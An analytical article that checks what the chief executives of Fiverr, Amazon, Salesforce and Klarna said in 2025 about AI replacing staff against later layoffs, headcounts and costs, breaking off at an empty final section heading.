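# What the heads of Amazon, Fiverr, Salesforce and Klarna said in 2025 about AI replacing staff

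## Warnings and forecasts in the Fiverr and Amazon memos

In 2025 the chief executives of four companies made widely reported statements about AI and their employees' jobs. In April Micha Kaufman of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance services, told his staff that AI was coming for their jobs. In May Sebastian Siemiatkowski of Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had heavily promoted its AI customer service, said it was hiring people for that work again. In June Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce, which excludes warehouse, delivery and shop workers. Around the start of September Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, said AI had let him cut 4,000 customer support staff.

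The four executives made different kinds of claim, which need different checks. Kaufman gave a warning that named a danger and told people how to prepare, but included no figure. Jassy made a forecast, which later staff numbers can confirm or contradict. Benioff reported a replacement that had already happened, so evidence for it should already exist. Siemiatkowski announced a reversal, which needs checking for how much of the earlier policy he undid.

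A company or department can reduce its headcount (the number of people in it at a given date) by dismissing people, by not replacing those who leave (attrition), or by moving employees to other jobs in the same company (redeployment). Redeployment shrinks a department but leaves the company's total unchanged. An executive who credits AI with a smaller team may mean any of these.

### Fiverr

Kaufman sent his Fiverr memo in early April 2025 and later published it on social media. "AI is coming for your jobs. Heck, it's coming for my job too," he wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *‘AI is coming for your jobs. It’s coming for my job too’*. He said this applied to programmers, designers, product managers, data scientists, lawyers, customer support reps, salespeople and finance staff. He warned that anyone who did not retrain would face a change of career "in a matter of months".

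Kaufman advised each employee to seek out and learn from the colleagues who knew most about the latest AI tools, and to become a "prompt engineer", a person skilled at writing instructions for AI models. ITPro pointed to research by the software company VMware in which models wrote better prompts for themselves than people did, so that last tip may not have been good advice. Kaufman also asked staff to help make the organisation more efficient with AI. He argued that it made no sense to hire "before we learn how to do more with what we have". He told Fortune (2025) that the memo was a wake-up call, and Fortune judged its message essentially the same as one the head of the e-commerce company Shopify had just sent to his employees.

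A later post was more cheerful. In an interview about it, CTech's *AI is coming for your job*, Kaufman said that in a utopian world every employee would automate 100% of their current work, because Fiverr would then have all their time for creativity, intuition and original ideas. The interviewer pointed out that he had now said both that AI was coming for people's jobs and that it was not. Kaufman replied that if he kept doing tasks that AI already did better, he would be in trouble, "because there will be others who can do my job better". He was describing competition from workers who use AI well, which is a much weaker claim than the sentence that made the memo famous. Sharon Steiner, Fiverr's head of human resources, said in the same interview that Kaufman had meant the letter to shake people up.

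On 15 September 2025 Kaufman announced that Fiverr would lay off about 250 people. Press accounts differ on the share of staff affected. Tech.co's *Fiverr to Lay Off 250 Workers In AI Refocus Effort* gave around 30%, based on 762 employees in December 2024, though 250 out of 762 is about 33%. CTech's *Fiverr cuts 250 jobs as CEO declares shift to AI-first strategy* gave roughly 25%, which would imply about 1,000 employees. The higher share seems more reliable because it comes with a dated headcount.

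Kaufman wanted "an AI-first company that's leaner, faster", with a smaller, more productive team and far fewer layers of management, according to Engadget's *Fiverr is laying off 250 employees to become an 'AI-first company'*. He also wrote that Fiverr now had to simplify the infrastructure it had built up over many years, which called for different skills and a return to the habits of a startup. "Change requires a painful reset," he told staff, according to Globes' *Fiverr to lay off 30% of workforce* (2025).

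The April memo contains both a prediction about AI and notice of a management decision. The list of occupations is a loose prediction about technology, with no number of jobs and no date except the "matter of months" for people who failed to adapt. In the passage on hiring, Kaufman was telling employees about a policy, since whether Fiverr took on more people was his choice.

The September cut cannot show that the prediction came true, because Kaufman both made the prediction and ordered the cut. If AI had taken over the work of 250 people, he could have said which work. He did write that Fiverr already used AI in coding, marketing and customer care, as PYMNTS's *Fiverr Lays Off 250 Employees and Pivots to ‘AI-Focused Infrastructure’* reported. But his reasons for the cut were surplus layers, overgrown systems and the wrong mix of skills, all problems that companies had long before AI. Globes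 noted that Fiverr's share price had weakened sharply over several years because investors feared AI would damage its business. AI may therefore have led to job losses at Fiverr by threatening the company's income, without doing any of the employees' work. On the published evidence, the memo gave notice that hiring would slow, and nothing in it shows that Kaufman had already decided on dismissals in April.

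### Amazon's memo of 17 June 2025

Amazon is much larger than Fiverr, with 1.56 million employees at the end of March 2025, about 350,000 of them in corporate jobs, according to *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks* (Day and Soper, 2025). Jassy emailed his message to employees on 17 June, and Amazon posted the full text on its website the same day.

Most of Jassy's memo is about products. He described a new version of the Alexa voice assistant, tools for sellers and advertisers, and Amazon's own AI chips. He predicted billions of AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a user or another system. He wrote that within Amazon, AI had improved stock placement, demand forecasting and the efficiency of warehouse robots, and that the company had used it to rebuild its customer service chatbot. Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services finished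 or in progress, which he called a small fraction of what was to come.

Jassy discussed jobs in three sentences near the end of his memo. He wrote that AI should change how people work, and that Amazon would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs" that existed then and more people doing other kinds of jobs. On its own, this doesn't imply any change in the total number of employees, since a company that cut 1,000 administrators and hired 1,000 engineers would fit the description.

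Jassy then said he did not know how the losses and gains would balance: "It's hard to know exactly where this nets out over time". But in the same sentence he said he expected efficiency gains from using AI across the company to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within "the next few years". He was therefore fairly confident that the workforce would shrink in the medium term, but unsure by how much or what would happen in the long run.

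That expectation is the forecast, and it has three parts: Amazon's total corporate headcount will fall, it will fall within a few years, and the cause will be efficiency gains from AI. Jassy gave no exact end date. If the corporate workforce shrank as he expected but for some other reason, the forecast would still be wrong about the cause.

Jassy wanted a flatter company before he wrote the AI memo. In a note to employees in September 2024, nine months earlier, he had complained of excess layers of decision-making. In the memo he wrote that Amazon would keep trying to operate like "the world's largest start-up", praised "scrappier teams" and recalled the lean ones he had joined in 1997. He described AI as "a substantial catalyst" for all this.

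Two weeks later he repeated the main points. He said that AI agents now did coding, analytics and research at Amazon, and that certain roles would need fewer people (Fortune, 2025).

### Thirty thousand cuts and several explanations

The first large round of cuts came on 28 October 2025, when Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote to employees that the company would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Most affected employees would have 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and the company expected to keep hiring in "key strategic areas" in 2026. Her main explanation in the letter, which Amazon published, was organisational. The company wanted less bureaucracy, fewer layers and more money for its biggest bets.

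Galetti mentioned AI further down, where she explained why a company that was doing well should cut jobs. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and said that it let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". Jassy had made a different argument in June, when he expected AI to do some of the work and leave less of it for people. Galetti argued that AI had quickened the competition and that a company with many layers would be too slow to keep up. By her reasoning, an employer could cut thousands of managers without having automated any tasks.

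Two days later Jassy largely withdrew even that. On a call about the quarter's results, he said the cuts were not really financially driven and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He gave culture as the reason, saying Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it ended up with many more people and layers, which weakened the authority of the employees who did the actual work. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* quotes the remarks at length.

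Outside evidence gives Jassy's account some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon's workforce had doubled during the pandemic, and Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told HR Dive that the cuts were "trimming and right-sizing" after that expansion. Jassy's denial of a financial motive is harder to assess. Amazon's profit had risen nearly 40% in the latest quarter, to about $21 billion, according to the Inquirer. But Fortune (2025) described the October round as cost-cutting by a company that was spending more and more on AI, and Amazon's accounts fit that description. Free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025, mainly because of spending on AI infrastructure. If that spending put pressure on other budgets, the cost of AI contributed to the cuts. This is an inference from the accounts, and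 it contradicts Jassy's statement.

On 28 January 2026 Galetti announced approximately 16,000 more cuts. In her second letter on Amazon's website, she repeated her argument about layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI. She explained that some teams had finished their reorganisation in October and others only now. This is plausible, because news reports before the October announcement had already suggested as many as 30,000 cuts, according to Michigan Public (2025), and the two rounds together match that number. The January cuts therefore look like the second half of one plan, and they are poor evidence that AI had become more capable in the three months between. Galetti added that regular broad reductions were "not our plan", though every team would continue to make adjustments.

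Jassy himself made the best case for the June forecast in his letter to shareholders of 9 April 2026. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, needed a new inference engine, the software that takes in requests and runs a trained model to answer them. Jassy wrote that such a job might normally take 40 people about a year. Six engineers did it in 76 days with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Counting calendar days, that is 456 person-days instead of 14,600, or about one thirty-second of the labour.

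This gain comes from a single project that Jassy chose for a letter to investors, though a gain of that size across the company would make a smaller workforce plausible. He described the engineers as "very skilled", and the figure of 40 people is his estimate for a version of the project that nobody carried out. He did not connect the gain with the layoffs. Later in the letter, he said the primary reason for flattening the organisation was the wish to operate like a startup.

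### The smaller rounds of 2026

Amazon has announced no cuts as large as January's since then, so Galetti's assurance has held for broad reductions. Smaller cuts became frequent in the second half of the year. In July the company confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence unit, one of the groups that develop its AI, but did not say how many, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). In August it cut 121 corporate and warehouse jobs in Washington state. The 49 people given notice at one building in Bellevue ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president in the legal department, according to Schlosser's *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* (2026).

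October brought hundreds of cuts in the retail division. Customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering were among the teams that lost people, as Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reported. Jassy had listed customer service and help for sellers in June 2025 among the areas where Amazon was already using generative AI, so automation is a reasonable suspicion here. The overlap is no proof of it. (About 95 job cuts in a Washington state notice the following month belong to this same round and do not add to it.)

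Amazon cut jobs again on 1 December 2026, in its Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources units. Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, put the number at fewer than 1,000. In KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), spokesman Brad Glasser said the company had "adjusted parts of our teams in particular businesses" because it believed the new structure would serve its priorities better. He spoke of a "relatively small number of roles". EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused these cuts.

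### Whether the forecast has come true

Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs total 30,000 roles, or 8.6% of a corporate workforce of about 350,000. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* rounded this up to 9% and CIO Africa to "nearly 10 percent". Adding 2,000 roles for the smaller rounds of 2026, which is probably an overestimate, would bring the share to 9.1%.

These percentages measure roles cut, whereas Jassy's forecast was about net headcount. Galetti did call the October figure an "overall reduction" that took account of hiring in other areas, so those 14,000 may be close to a net number for that reorganisation. She did not describe the 16,000 in January that way. In both rounds, some people will have found other posts at Amazon during their 90 days, which does not reduce headcount, and the company kept hiring.

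Ordinary turnover could easily outweigh these layoffs. If, for illustration, a tenth of Amazon's corporate employees left voluntarily each year, that would be 35,000 people, more than both large rounds of layoffs combined. With the 30,000 cuts included, Amazon would have to hire 65,000 people within the year to keep its corporate headcount level. Hiring 50,000 would leave the total down by 15,000, or about 4%, half the drop the layoffs alone would cause, while hiring 70,000 would raise it by 5,000.

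The available headcount figures do not show how Amazon's corporate workforce changed. The 350,000 is a round number from 2025 press reports. Neither Jassy's memo nor Galetti's letters give a corporate headcount, and reports of the later cuts give no newer figure to compare it with. The whole company had 1.56 million employees in March 2025 and 1.58 million according to reports of the January cuts, but most of them work in warehouses, and seasonal hiring there could hide the loss of 30,000 office jobs.

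The cuts neither confirm nor refute Jassy's forecast. Amazon's corporate workforce is probably smaller than it was in June 2025, because 30,000 posts would be hard to refill and the company kept saying that it wanted to be lean. That would match the first part of his forecast. The strongest evidence against the second part, that AI would be the cause, is his own statement that the October cuts were not AI-driven. Amazon has not attributed a later round to AI either. His "not right now" left room for that to change, and his forecast covered "the next few years", of which only eighteen months had passed by December 2026. To settle the question, Amazon would have to publish a corporate headcount on the same basis as the 350,000 and give some account of which work its AI agents had taken over.

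## Salesforce's claim that AI had replaced support work

Marc Benioff of Salesforce described a staff reduction he had already made, whereas Jassy had forecast job losses over the next few years. In June 2025 Benioff said that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work at his company. In July he told an interviewer he doubted that AI explained other companies' large layoffs. In a podcast released at the end of August, he said he had cut his own support headcount from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce handles its customer support with Agentforce, its own platform for building AI agents, so all three statements were also about a product it sells.

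### What "30% to 50% of the work" could mean

Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass*, asked Benioff what the figure looked like inside the company, and he gave two examples. In support, he said, AI agents had held over a million conversations with customers while people held about a million, and the cost of support had fallen by 17%. In sales, AI agents could follow up the leads (potential customers) that salespeople had never called back. Neither example gives AI's share of all the work at the company, which has 75,000 people, and Salesforce does not appear to have published a definition of the figure.

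The percentage could refer to hours of labour or to the number of tasks, in which case a two-minute answer would count as much as a week of negotiation. In the sales example, AI is also doing work that nobody did before. If salespeople work 100 hours and AI agents follow up old leads that would have taken them another 50, AI has done a third of the work, which is within Benioff's range, without taking over anything the salespeople were doing.

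March (2025) suggested in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles* that the true figure might be nearer 30%, since Google had put AI's share of its own work at about 10%. The comparison is useful only if both companies measured the same thing.

In the July interview Benioff also argued against the idea that AI would cause mass unemployment. He said he kept asking other chief executives "what AI are they using for these big layoffs?" He estimated that language models were perhaps 50% or 60% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with Salesforce's data, so people still had to check the output. If there was a way to replace people wholesale, he said, "I can't figure it out". When Kahn asked whether support staff were moving to other jobs or the workforce was shrinking, Benioff said he was constantly moving people around.

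A month later, on The Logan Bartlett Show, Benioff said he had reduced support "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". That is a cut of 44%. Burleigh (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*, called it a change of tune. The tone did change, but this statement is compatible with his earlier one if most of the 4,000 people took other jobs at Salesforce. March wrote in mid-July that the company had hinted earlier in the year at plans to redeploy 4,500 support staff.

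### How Agentforce handles a question

Customers can type questions on Salesforce's help site, where an AI agent answers them. Salesforce describes the parts of the system in its annual report for the year to January 2026. A language model interprets the question. The system searches the company's documents and records for relevant passages, and the model bases its answer on them (a method called retrieval-augmented generation). The agent can also carry out tasks, such as changing a record, through Salesforce's other software, within set permissions.

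Agentforce sends other cases to the support employee best suited to handle them. It can also write a summary of the case, which should save the customer from starting again. Benioff also mentioned an "omni-channel supervisor", a tool that helps the AI agents and the staff work together.

Salesforce intends its AI agents and employees to do different work. In its annual report, the company assigns simple and repetitive tasks to the agents. On the earnings call for the quarter that ended in January 2025, it said that AI left its employees free for "the most nuanced issues", according to AlphaStreet's transcript.

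### Three million conversations

Benioff's main evidence was that AI agents and support staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers in the same period. He said the satisfaction scores were "about the same, which was stunning", but did not give them (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*).

Equal scores would show equal quality only if the AI and the staff had received similar cases. Salesforce says staff got the harder ones. If so, they may have done better work for the same score, because a customer whose sales data has vanished is harder to please than one who is looking for a setting.

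The number of jobs the AI agents could have replaced also depends on how difficult their conversations are. By Benioff's account, 5,000 people now handle half the conversations. If the other half would take people just as long, AI is doing the work of another 5,000, which more than explains a cut of 4,000. If those conversations would take people only a quarter as long, AI is doing the work of 1,250 people, or a fifth of the total, which leaves 2,750 of the job cuts unexplained. To account for all 4,000, the AI agents' conversations would have to take people 80% as long as the ones staff still handle. That seems high, since Salesforce itself calls the AI agents' work simple and repetitive. These estimates assume that staff only answer customers and that the number of problems stayed the same.

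The 17% fall in costs also points to a smaller effect, since 17% of 9,000 posts is about 1,500. But Benioff gave that percentage in July, when the reduction may have been incomplete. Spending on staff may also have fallen by more than 17%, because the cost of running AI agents would have offset some of the savings.

Benioff's comparison also doesn't account for repeat contacts. A customer whose first answer doesn't work comes back, and one problem becomes two conversations, perhaps one with the AI and one with a person. The company's resolution rates suggest this could matter. In February, Salesforce (2025) reported that Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations on the help site and resolved 84% of them. Kahn put the rate at 85% in July. In April 2026 the company gave a rate of 63%, over 2.6 million conversations, without explaining the drop. It may have adopted a stricter definition,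 or the AI agents may have started to take harder questions. If the 63% rate had applied to the 1.5 million conversations of August 2025, about 555,000 would have ended without a solution. If all of those customers had then gone to a person, they would have made up more than a third of the staff's conversations.

Satisfaction scores also come only from customers who answer the survey, and someone who gives up on a chat halfway may never rate it. Someone who fails with the AI agent and then gets help from a person may rate only the person, or may give them a low score out of frustration with the AI agent. A fairer test would be to assign similar questions at random to AI agents and staff, then ask every customer a week later whether the problem was solved.

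### Where the 4,000 jobs went

When financial analysts pressed Benioff about the cut on an earnings call within days of the podcast, he answered that "it's hard for everybody to get their head around what's possible" and spoke about what Salesforce could do for its customers (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). A former employee had called his account a lie in a widely shared post and said the company's AI was not ready. Other critics pointed to ServiceNow, a competitor whose AI agents handled 75% of support queries while its headcount held steady. The ServiceNow case is the more useful objection because it shows that a company can automate most of its queries and still keep its staff.

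Salesforce has given two explanations of the number. In September 2025 a spokesperson told Burleigh that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, or replace engineers who left. The spokesperson said the company had also moved "hundreds" of employees to professional services, sales and customer success, which helps customers get value from the software.

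In February 2026 a spokesperson said that "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees" (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). The spokesperson attributed the reduction to redeployment, unfilled posts and attrition over several months. According to Bacudo, the company also said it had redeployed the roles internally, mainly from support to sales.

Neither explanation gives a number for each route. The combinations below are invented, but each adds up to 4,000 and is consistent with the statements.

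| Dismissed | Left and not replaced | Redeployed | Fits September 2025? | Fits February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 3,300 | 700 | Yes | Yes, except for "mainly to sales" |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 700 | Yes, though the statement mentions no dismissals | Literally, except for "mainly to sales" |
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | No, far more than "hundreds" | Yes |

The two statements conflict over how many people were redeployed. If most of the 4,000 moved to sales, that is more than 2,000 people, too many to call "hundreds". Both statements could be true if "roles" means posts in the budget. Salesforce could have closed a support post, opened a sales post and hired someone new for it, so that thousands of roles moved from support to sales but only hundreds of people did. This is a guess, though it fits the wording of both statements. If it is right, we learn little from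 the February account about what happened to the people who used to work in support.

The September version is the better supported of the two, because Salesforce (2026) wrote in an article about its workforce that it had redeployed "hundreds of support engineers" over the previous year and had not backfilled other roles.

That leaves more than 3,000 lost posts to be explained by attrition and dismissal. Benioff was comparing the department with its size a year earlier, so if attrition alone explained them, over a third of the support staff would have left within about a year without being replaced. That rate is possible but high. Some of the 9,000 may have been contractors, whose departures the company would not count as employee layoffs.

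Salesforce did dismiss some staff at the time, cutting 93 jobs in Washington state in September 2025, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*. The forecast in Salesforce's *CRM Q2 FY26 Earnings Press Release* also included restructuring costs of $0.30 a share for August to October 2025, or about $289 million on 962 million shares. Attrition costs a company very little, so a charge of that size suggests that Salesforce was paying people to leave. But the charge covers the whole company and could include other expenses, such as closing offices, so it doesn't show how many support staff lost their jobs.

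The two explanations also differ on the cause. In September the company said Agentforce had reduced the number of cases, making new hires unnecessary. In February the spokesperson said Salesforce "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI", which is hard to reconcile with "I need less heads". If AI agents answer questions that staff used to answer, and the company then leaves posts empty because there are fewer cases, AI has replaced some of the work, whether or not anyone was dismissed. Most likely, AI took over many of the simpler questions and Salesforce let the department shrink, mostly by not replacing people who left. It is still unknown how much of the reduction of 4,000 roles was due to AI.

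### The dispute over language models

In December 2025 The Information reported, in a story headlined "Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined", that executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on large language models. Benioff, by contrast, had promoted the product all year as a way to save money by using these models to automate work.

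A language model produces a likely response, so the same instruction can lead to different results. A fixed rule, which Salesforce calls "deterministic", does the same thing every time. One Salesforce customer, a home security company, had told its AI agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Salesforce and the customer replaced that step with a rule that sent the survey automatically, according to Bacudo.

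Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025), published on 27 December, conceded that language models alone could not make AI dependable enough for core business operations, where an answer that is only probably right is not good enough. It recommended using the models to understand a request and fixed logic for the critical steps, and called this a step forward for AI. In February a spokesperson told Bacudo that the company's confidence in language models had "increased, not declined", and that fixed triggers were a standard design choice.

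The company and its critics agree that the models need rules around them but disagree about whether adding those rules is a retreat. Benioff's own estimate in July that the models were 90% accurate at best was already a good reason to add them. A company can trust a model more than it did a year earlier and still have learned not to let it run every step.

The executives' reported remarks were about how to build a product, and they don't show the regret over cutting 4,000 jobs that some headlines attributed to Salesforce. In February the company denied that it had reconsidered any workforce decision because of reliability problems. It was still leaving support jobs unfilled in April, which is consistent with that denial.

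### Support, engineers and total headcount in 2026

The April article is the company's fullest account of what happened to redeployed staff. Some found new jobs through an internal job-matching system, and some groups of engineers moved together. One support engineer moved to contract renewals. She had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, but she could handle the technical complaints that made customers want to leave. Salesforce wrote that keeping such people almost always costs less than letting them go. The article is promotional and describes only people for whom the move worked out.

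Benioff has since said more about engineers than about support. Salesforce had already stopped hiring engineers by July 2025, and in June 2026 he said it would add none in the coming year because AI had raised their productivity by more than 30%. The company's main example was a software migration that its teams had expected to take 231 days but finished in 13 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). Engineers wrote the rules and model examples and reviewed the results, while the AI did the repetitive building, testing and fixing. The 18-fold gain in speed comes from one well-defined project, so the 30% figure is probably a better guide to the work as a whole.

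Besides freezing new posts, Salesforce cut existing ones. In June, layoffs reached the teams for Agentforce and two other products, Sunil (2026) reported in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*. In August the company announced 133 more job cuts in Washington state and San Francisco. The 59 in Washington included many software and technical-support engineers, and the official notices did not mention AI, according to Stan. Salesforce made further cuts in November but did not disclose how many. Kanchwala's report on that round, *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, described the 4,000 roles of 2025 as "redeployed", so the company's later account had by then replaced Benioff's in at least some of the press.

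Salesforce as a whole has not shrunk as its support department did. It had 76,453 employees at the end of January 2025, according to Stocknear's *Salesforce Inc. (CRM)*, and 83,334 a year later, according to the annual report. Part of this 9% rise came from buying Informatica, a data management company, in a deal that closed in the last quarter of that year. By August 2026, Stan put the total at roughly 80,000.

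## Klarna's partial return to human support staff

Eighteen months before Benioff made a similar claim, Klarna claimed that AI was doing the work of support staff. Siemiatkowski qualified Klarna's claim in May 2025. The company sells short-term credit to shoppers ("buy now, pay later"). In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's models, to answer customers' questions, such as whether a payment went through or how to get a refund.

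### The work of 700 people

A month after the launch, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time support staff. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the partnership, reports that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

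The 700 is a full-time equivalent, the number of full-time people needed to do a given amount of work, so a company can report one without having dismissed anybody. Klarna does not appear to have published its calculation. If 700 people each worked 160 hours a month, they would have just under 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, yet Klarna's figure for human staff was 11 minutes. The 700 and the 11 minutes could both be right if staff handled about four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting. In either case, the drop from 11 minutes to 2 shows how much time customers saved and greatly overstates the labour saved.

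Klarna outsourced its customer service, as Fortune (2024) noted, so contractors' employees had been doing this work. In a March 2025 news report carried by theSkimm, Siemiatkowski credited the assistant with replacing 700 full-time contract employees. Investors also thought the contractors would lose out. Shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres, plunged after the announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). It is unclear what happened to the contractors' employees. They may have been dismissed or assigned to other clients.

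Many news reports nevertheless said that Klarna fired 700 employees and then asked for them back. Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* added in its headline that the company "now wants some of them back". In August 2026, the Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) still said that Klarna had dismissed 700 employees. One reason for the confusion is that Klarna did lay off about 700 of its own employees, a tenth of its workforce, in 2022. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) said that it did so to make way for AI. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, Klarna announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2023, and the assistant arrived in 2024. There is no sign that Klarna rehired any of these people either.

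### The hiring freeze

Klarna's own headcount was falling for other reasons. Banking Dive (2025), citing the filing for Klarna's share listing, reported 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. These totals exclude contractors' staff, so the 700 are not part of the fall.

In 2023 Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates the freeze to December. After that, attrition, which Siemiatkowski put at 20% a year, was enough to shrink the company. At that rate, a company of 4,352 employees that hired nobody would have about 3,480 after a year, close to the number Klarna had at the end of 2024.

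AI is a less likely cause of the fall during 2023. More than half of the two-year reduction, 1,175 of 2,105 posts, came in that year, before the assistant existed and mostly before the freeze. A Klarna spokesperson said in February 2024 that AI did not directly explain the 2023 decline, though it was now affecting recruitment (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). A year later, Klarna told prospective investors in the filing that the reduction came from a decision to cut headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI". The spokesperson's explanation fits the dates better.

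Customer service costs followed a similar pattern. Fintech Takes pointed out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. It fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant and by $37 million in the assistant's first year. The $37 million is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted, but whatever cut costs in 2023 may also have cut them in 2024. On the other hand, Klarna's business grew in 2024, so its support costs might have risen without the assistant.

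Siemiatkowski's public statements went well beyond these results. In August 2024 he said the company spoke internally of "directionally about 2,000" employees, but gave no deadline. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* later described this goal as a cut he had already made. In the winter of 2024–25 he told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) dates the remark to February. Klarna then had about 3,400 employees and was paying contractors for a few thousand support staff, so he was plainly not running the company as if this were true.

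### The May 2025 interview

In an interview with Bloomberg, which The Star republished on 8 May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna would now invest in human support, and that it was critical to make clear to customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

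By "lower quality", Siemiatkowski may have meant Klarna's outsourced support as well as its AI, though many headlines applied the phrase only to AI. Klarna had increased its use of both during its lean years, and the people he now wanted to replace were the contractors' staff. If their service was poor, the AI assistant's success in matching human agents' customer satisfaction scores was less impressive than it had seemed.

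The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's AI assistant in 2024 and called it "underwhelming", according to Ivanova. It recited the company's documentation and soon passed him to a person, though he praised it for not making things up. His test and Siemiatkowski's complaint both concern the systems of 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence of what an assistant built on newer models can do.

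The pilot that Siemiatkowski announced had two workers, who worked remotely and logged in when they wanted to, "in an Uber type of setup". He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers, and eventually to replace the few thousand outsourced support staff. A spokesperson quoted by Outsource Accelerator also mentioned professionals and entrepreneurs as possible recruits. Ivanova reported that the workers could live anywhere in Sweden and that pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour.

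Accounts differ on whether the new support workers would be employees. The Star called them employees, and heise online's *After AI offensive* described the plan as insourcing, or bringing outsourced work back into the company. But Klarna told Ivanova it was hiring freelancers. If so, the company could replace every contractor without adding to its headcount. Gizmodo suspected the work would be exploitative. The reported pay is not obviously low, but a freelancer who logs in as needed may have no guaranteed hours.

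The interview changed less than the headlines implied:

| | Before the interview | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | The AI assistant handled about two-thirds | The same |
| Access to a person | Available | Explicitly promised |
| Human support | A few thousand contractors' staff | The same, plus two pilot workers |
| Employees who left | Not replaced | Not replaced; Klarna hired only freelance support staff |
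| Klarna's headcount | Down to about 3,000 | Expected to reach about 2,500 in a year |
| Main concern in support | Cost, by Siemiatkowski's account | Quality |

### Was it a reversal?

EMARKETER called the plan a "sharp reversal", and Siemiatkowski's own words are the strongest evidence for that description. Within months of claiming that AI could do every job, he said that customers must always be able to reach a person and that better human support was "the way of the future for us". If AI could do every job, Klarna would not need people in customer service.

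Klarna denied that it had reversed course. It told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first" and, in a statement quoted by Mousicos, called the pilot "not a step back from automation". On 16 May Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was handling 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. He said that, unlike at launch, it could tell customers why Klarna had rejected them for a service, and that it was taking over some "level-two support", the harder cases. According to Davis (2025), in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*, he said at an event in London in June that "two things can be true at the same time" and presented human support as a VIP service.

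The figures Klarna gave Kantrowitz are weak evidence that automation was speeding up. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats, repeat inquiries were down 25%, and chats took 2 minutes instead of 11, all the same as in its first month. If the assistant had moved on to harder work, at least one of these figures would probably have changed, so Klarna may have been repeating old results.

The rise from 700 to 800 full-time equivalents is also hard to interpret. In 2024 Klarna counted one full-time equivalent for every 3,300 conversations a month, and in 2025 one for every 1,600 errands. This may be because an errand takes several conversations, or because the assistant's work has become more demanding. According to Finextra, Klarna's results for early 2025 show support costs per transaction 40% lower than two years before, with satisfaction unchanged, but the assistant was not yet in use for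 most of the first year.

Still, nothing in these figures suggests that Klarna was taking work away from the AI. It kept the assistant, continued not to replace most people who left and expected to keep shrinking. Siemiatkowski did reverse his plan for outsourcing and his public position on how much AI could already do. He came close to admitting the change in his position on AI when he told Kantrowitz that he could be put in "the Elon Musk box", with people who promise to do in three months what takes three years.

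### After the share listing

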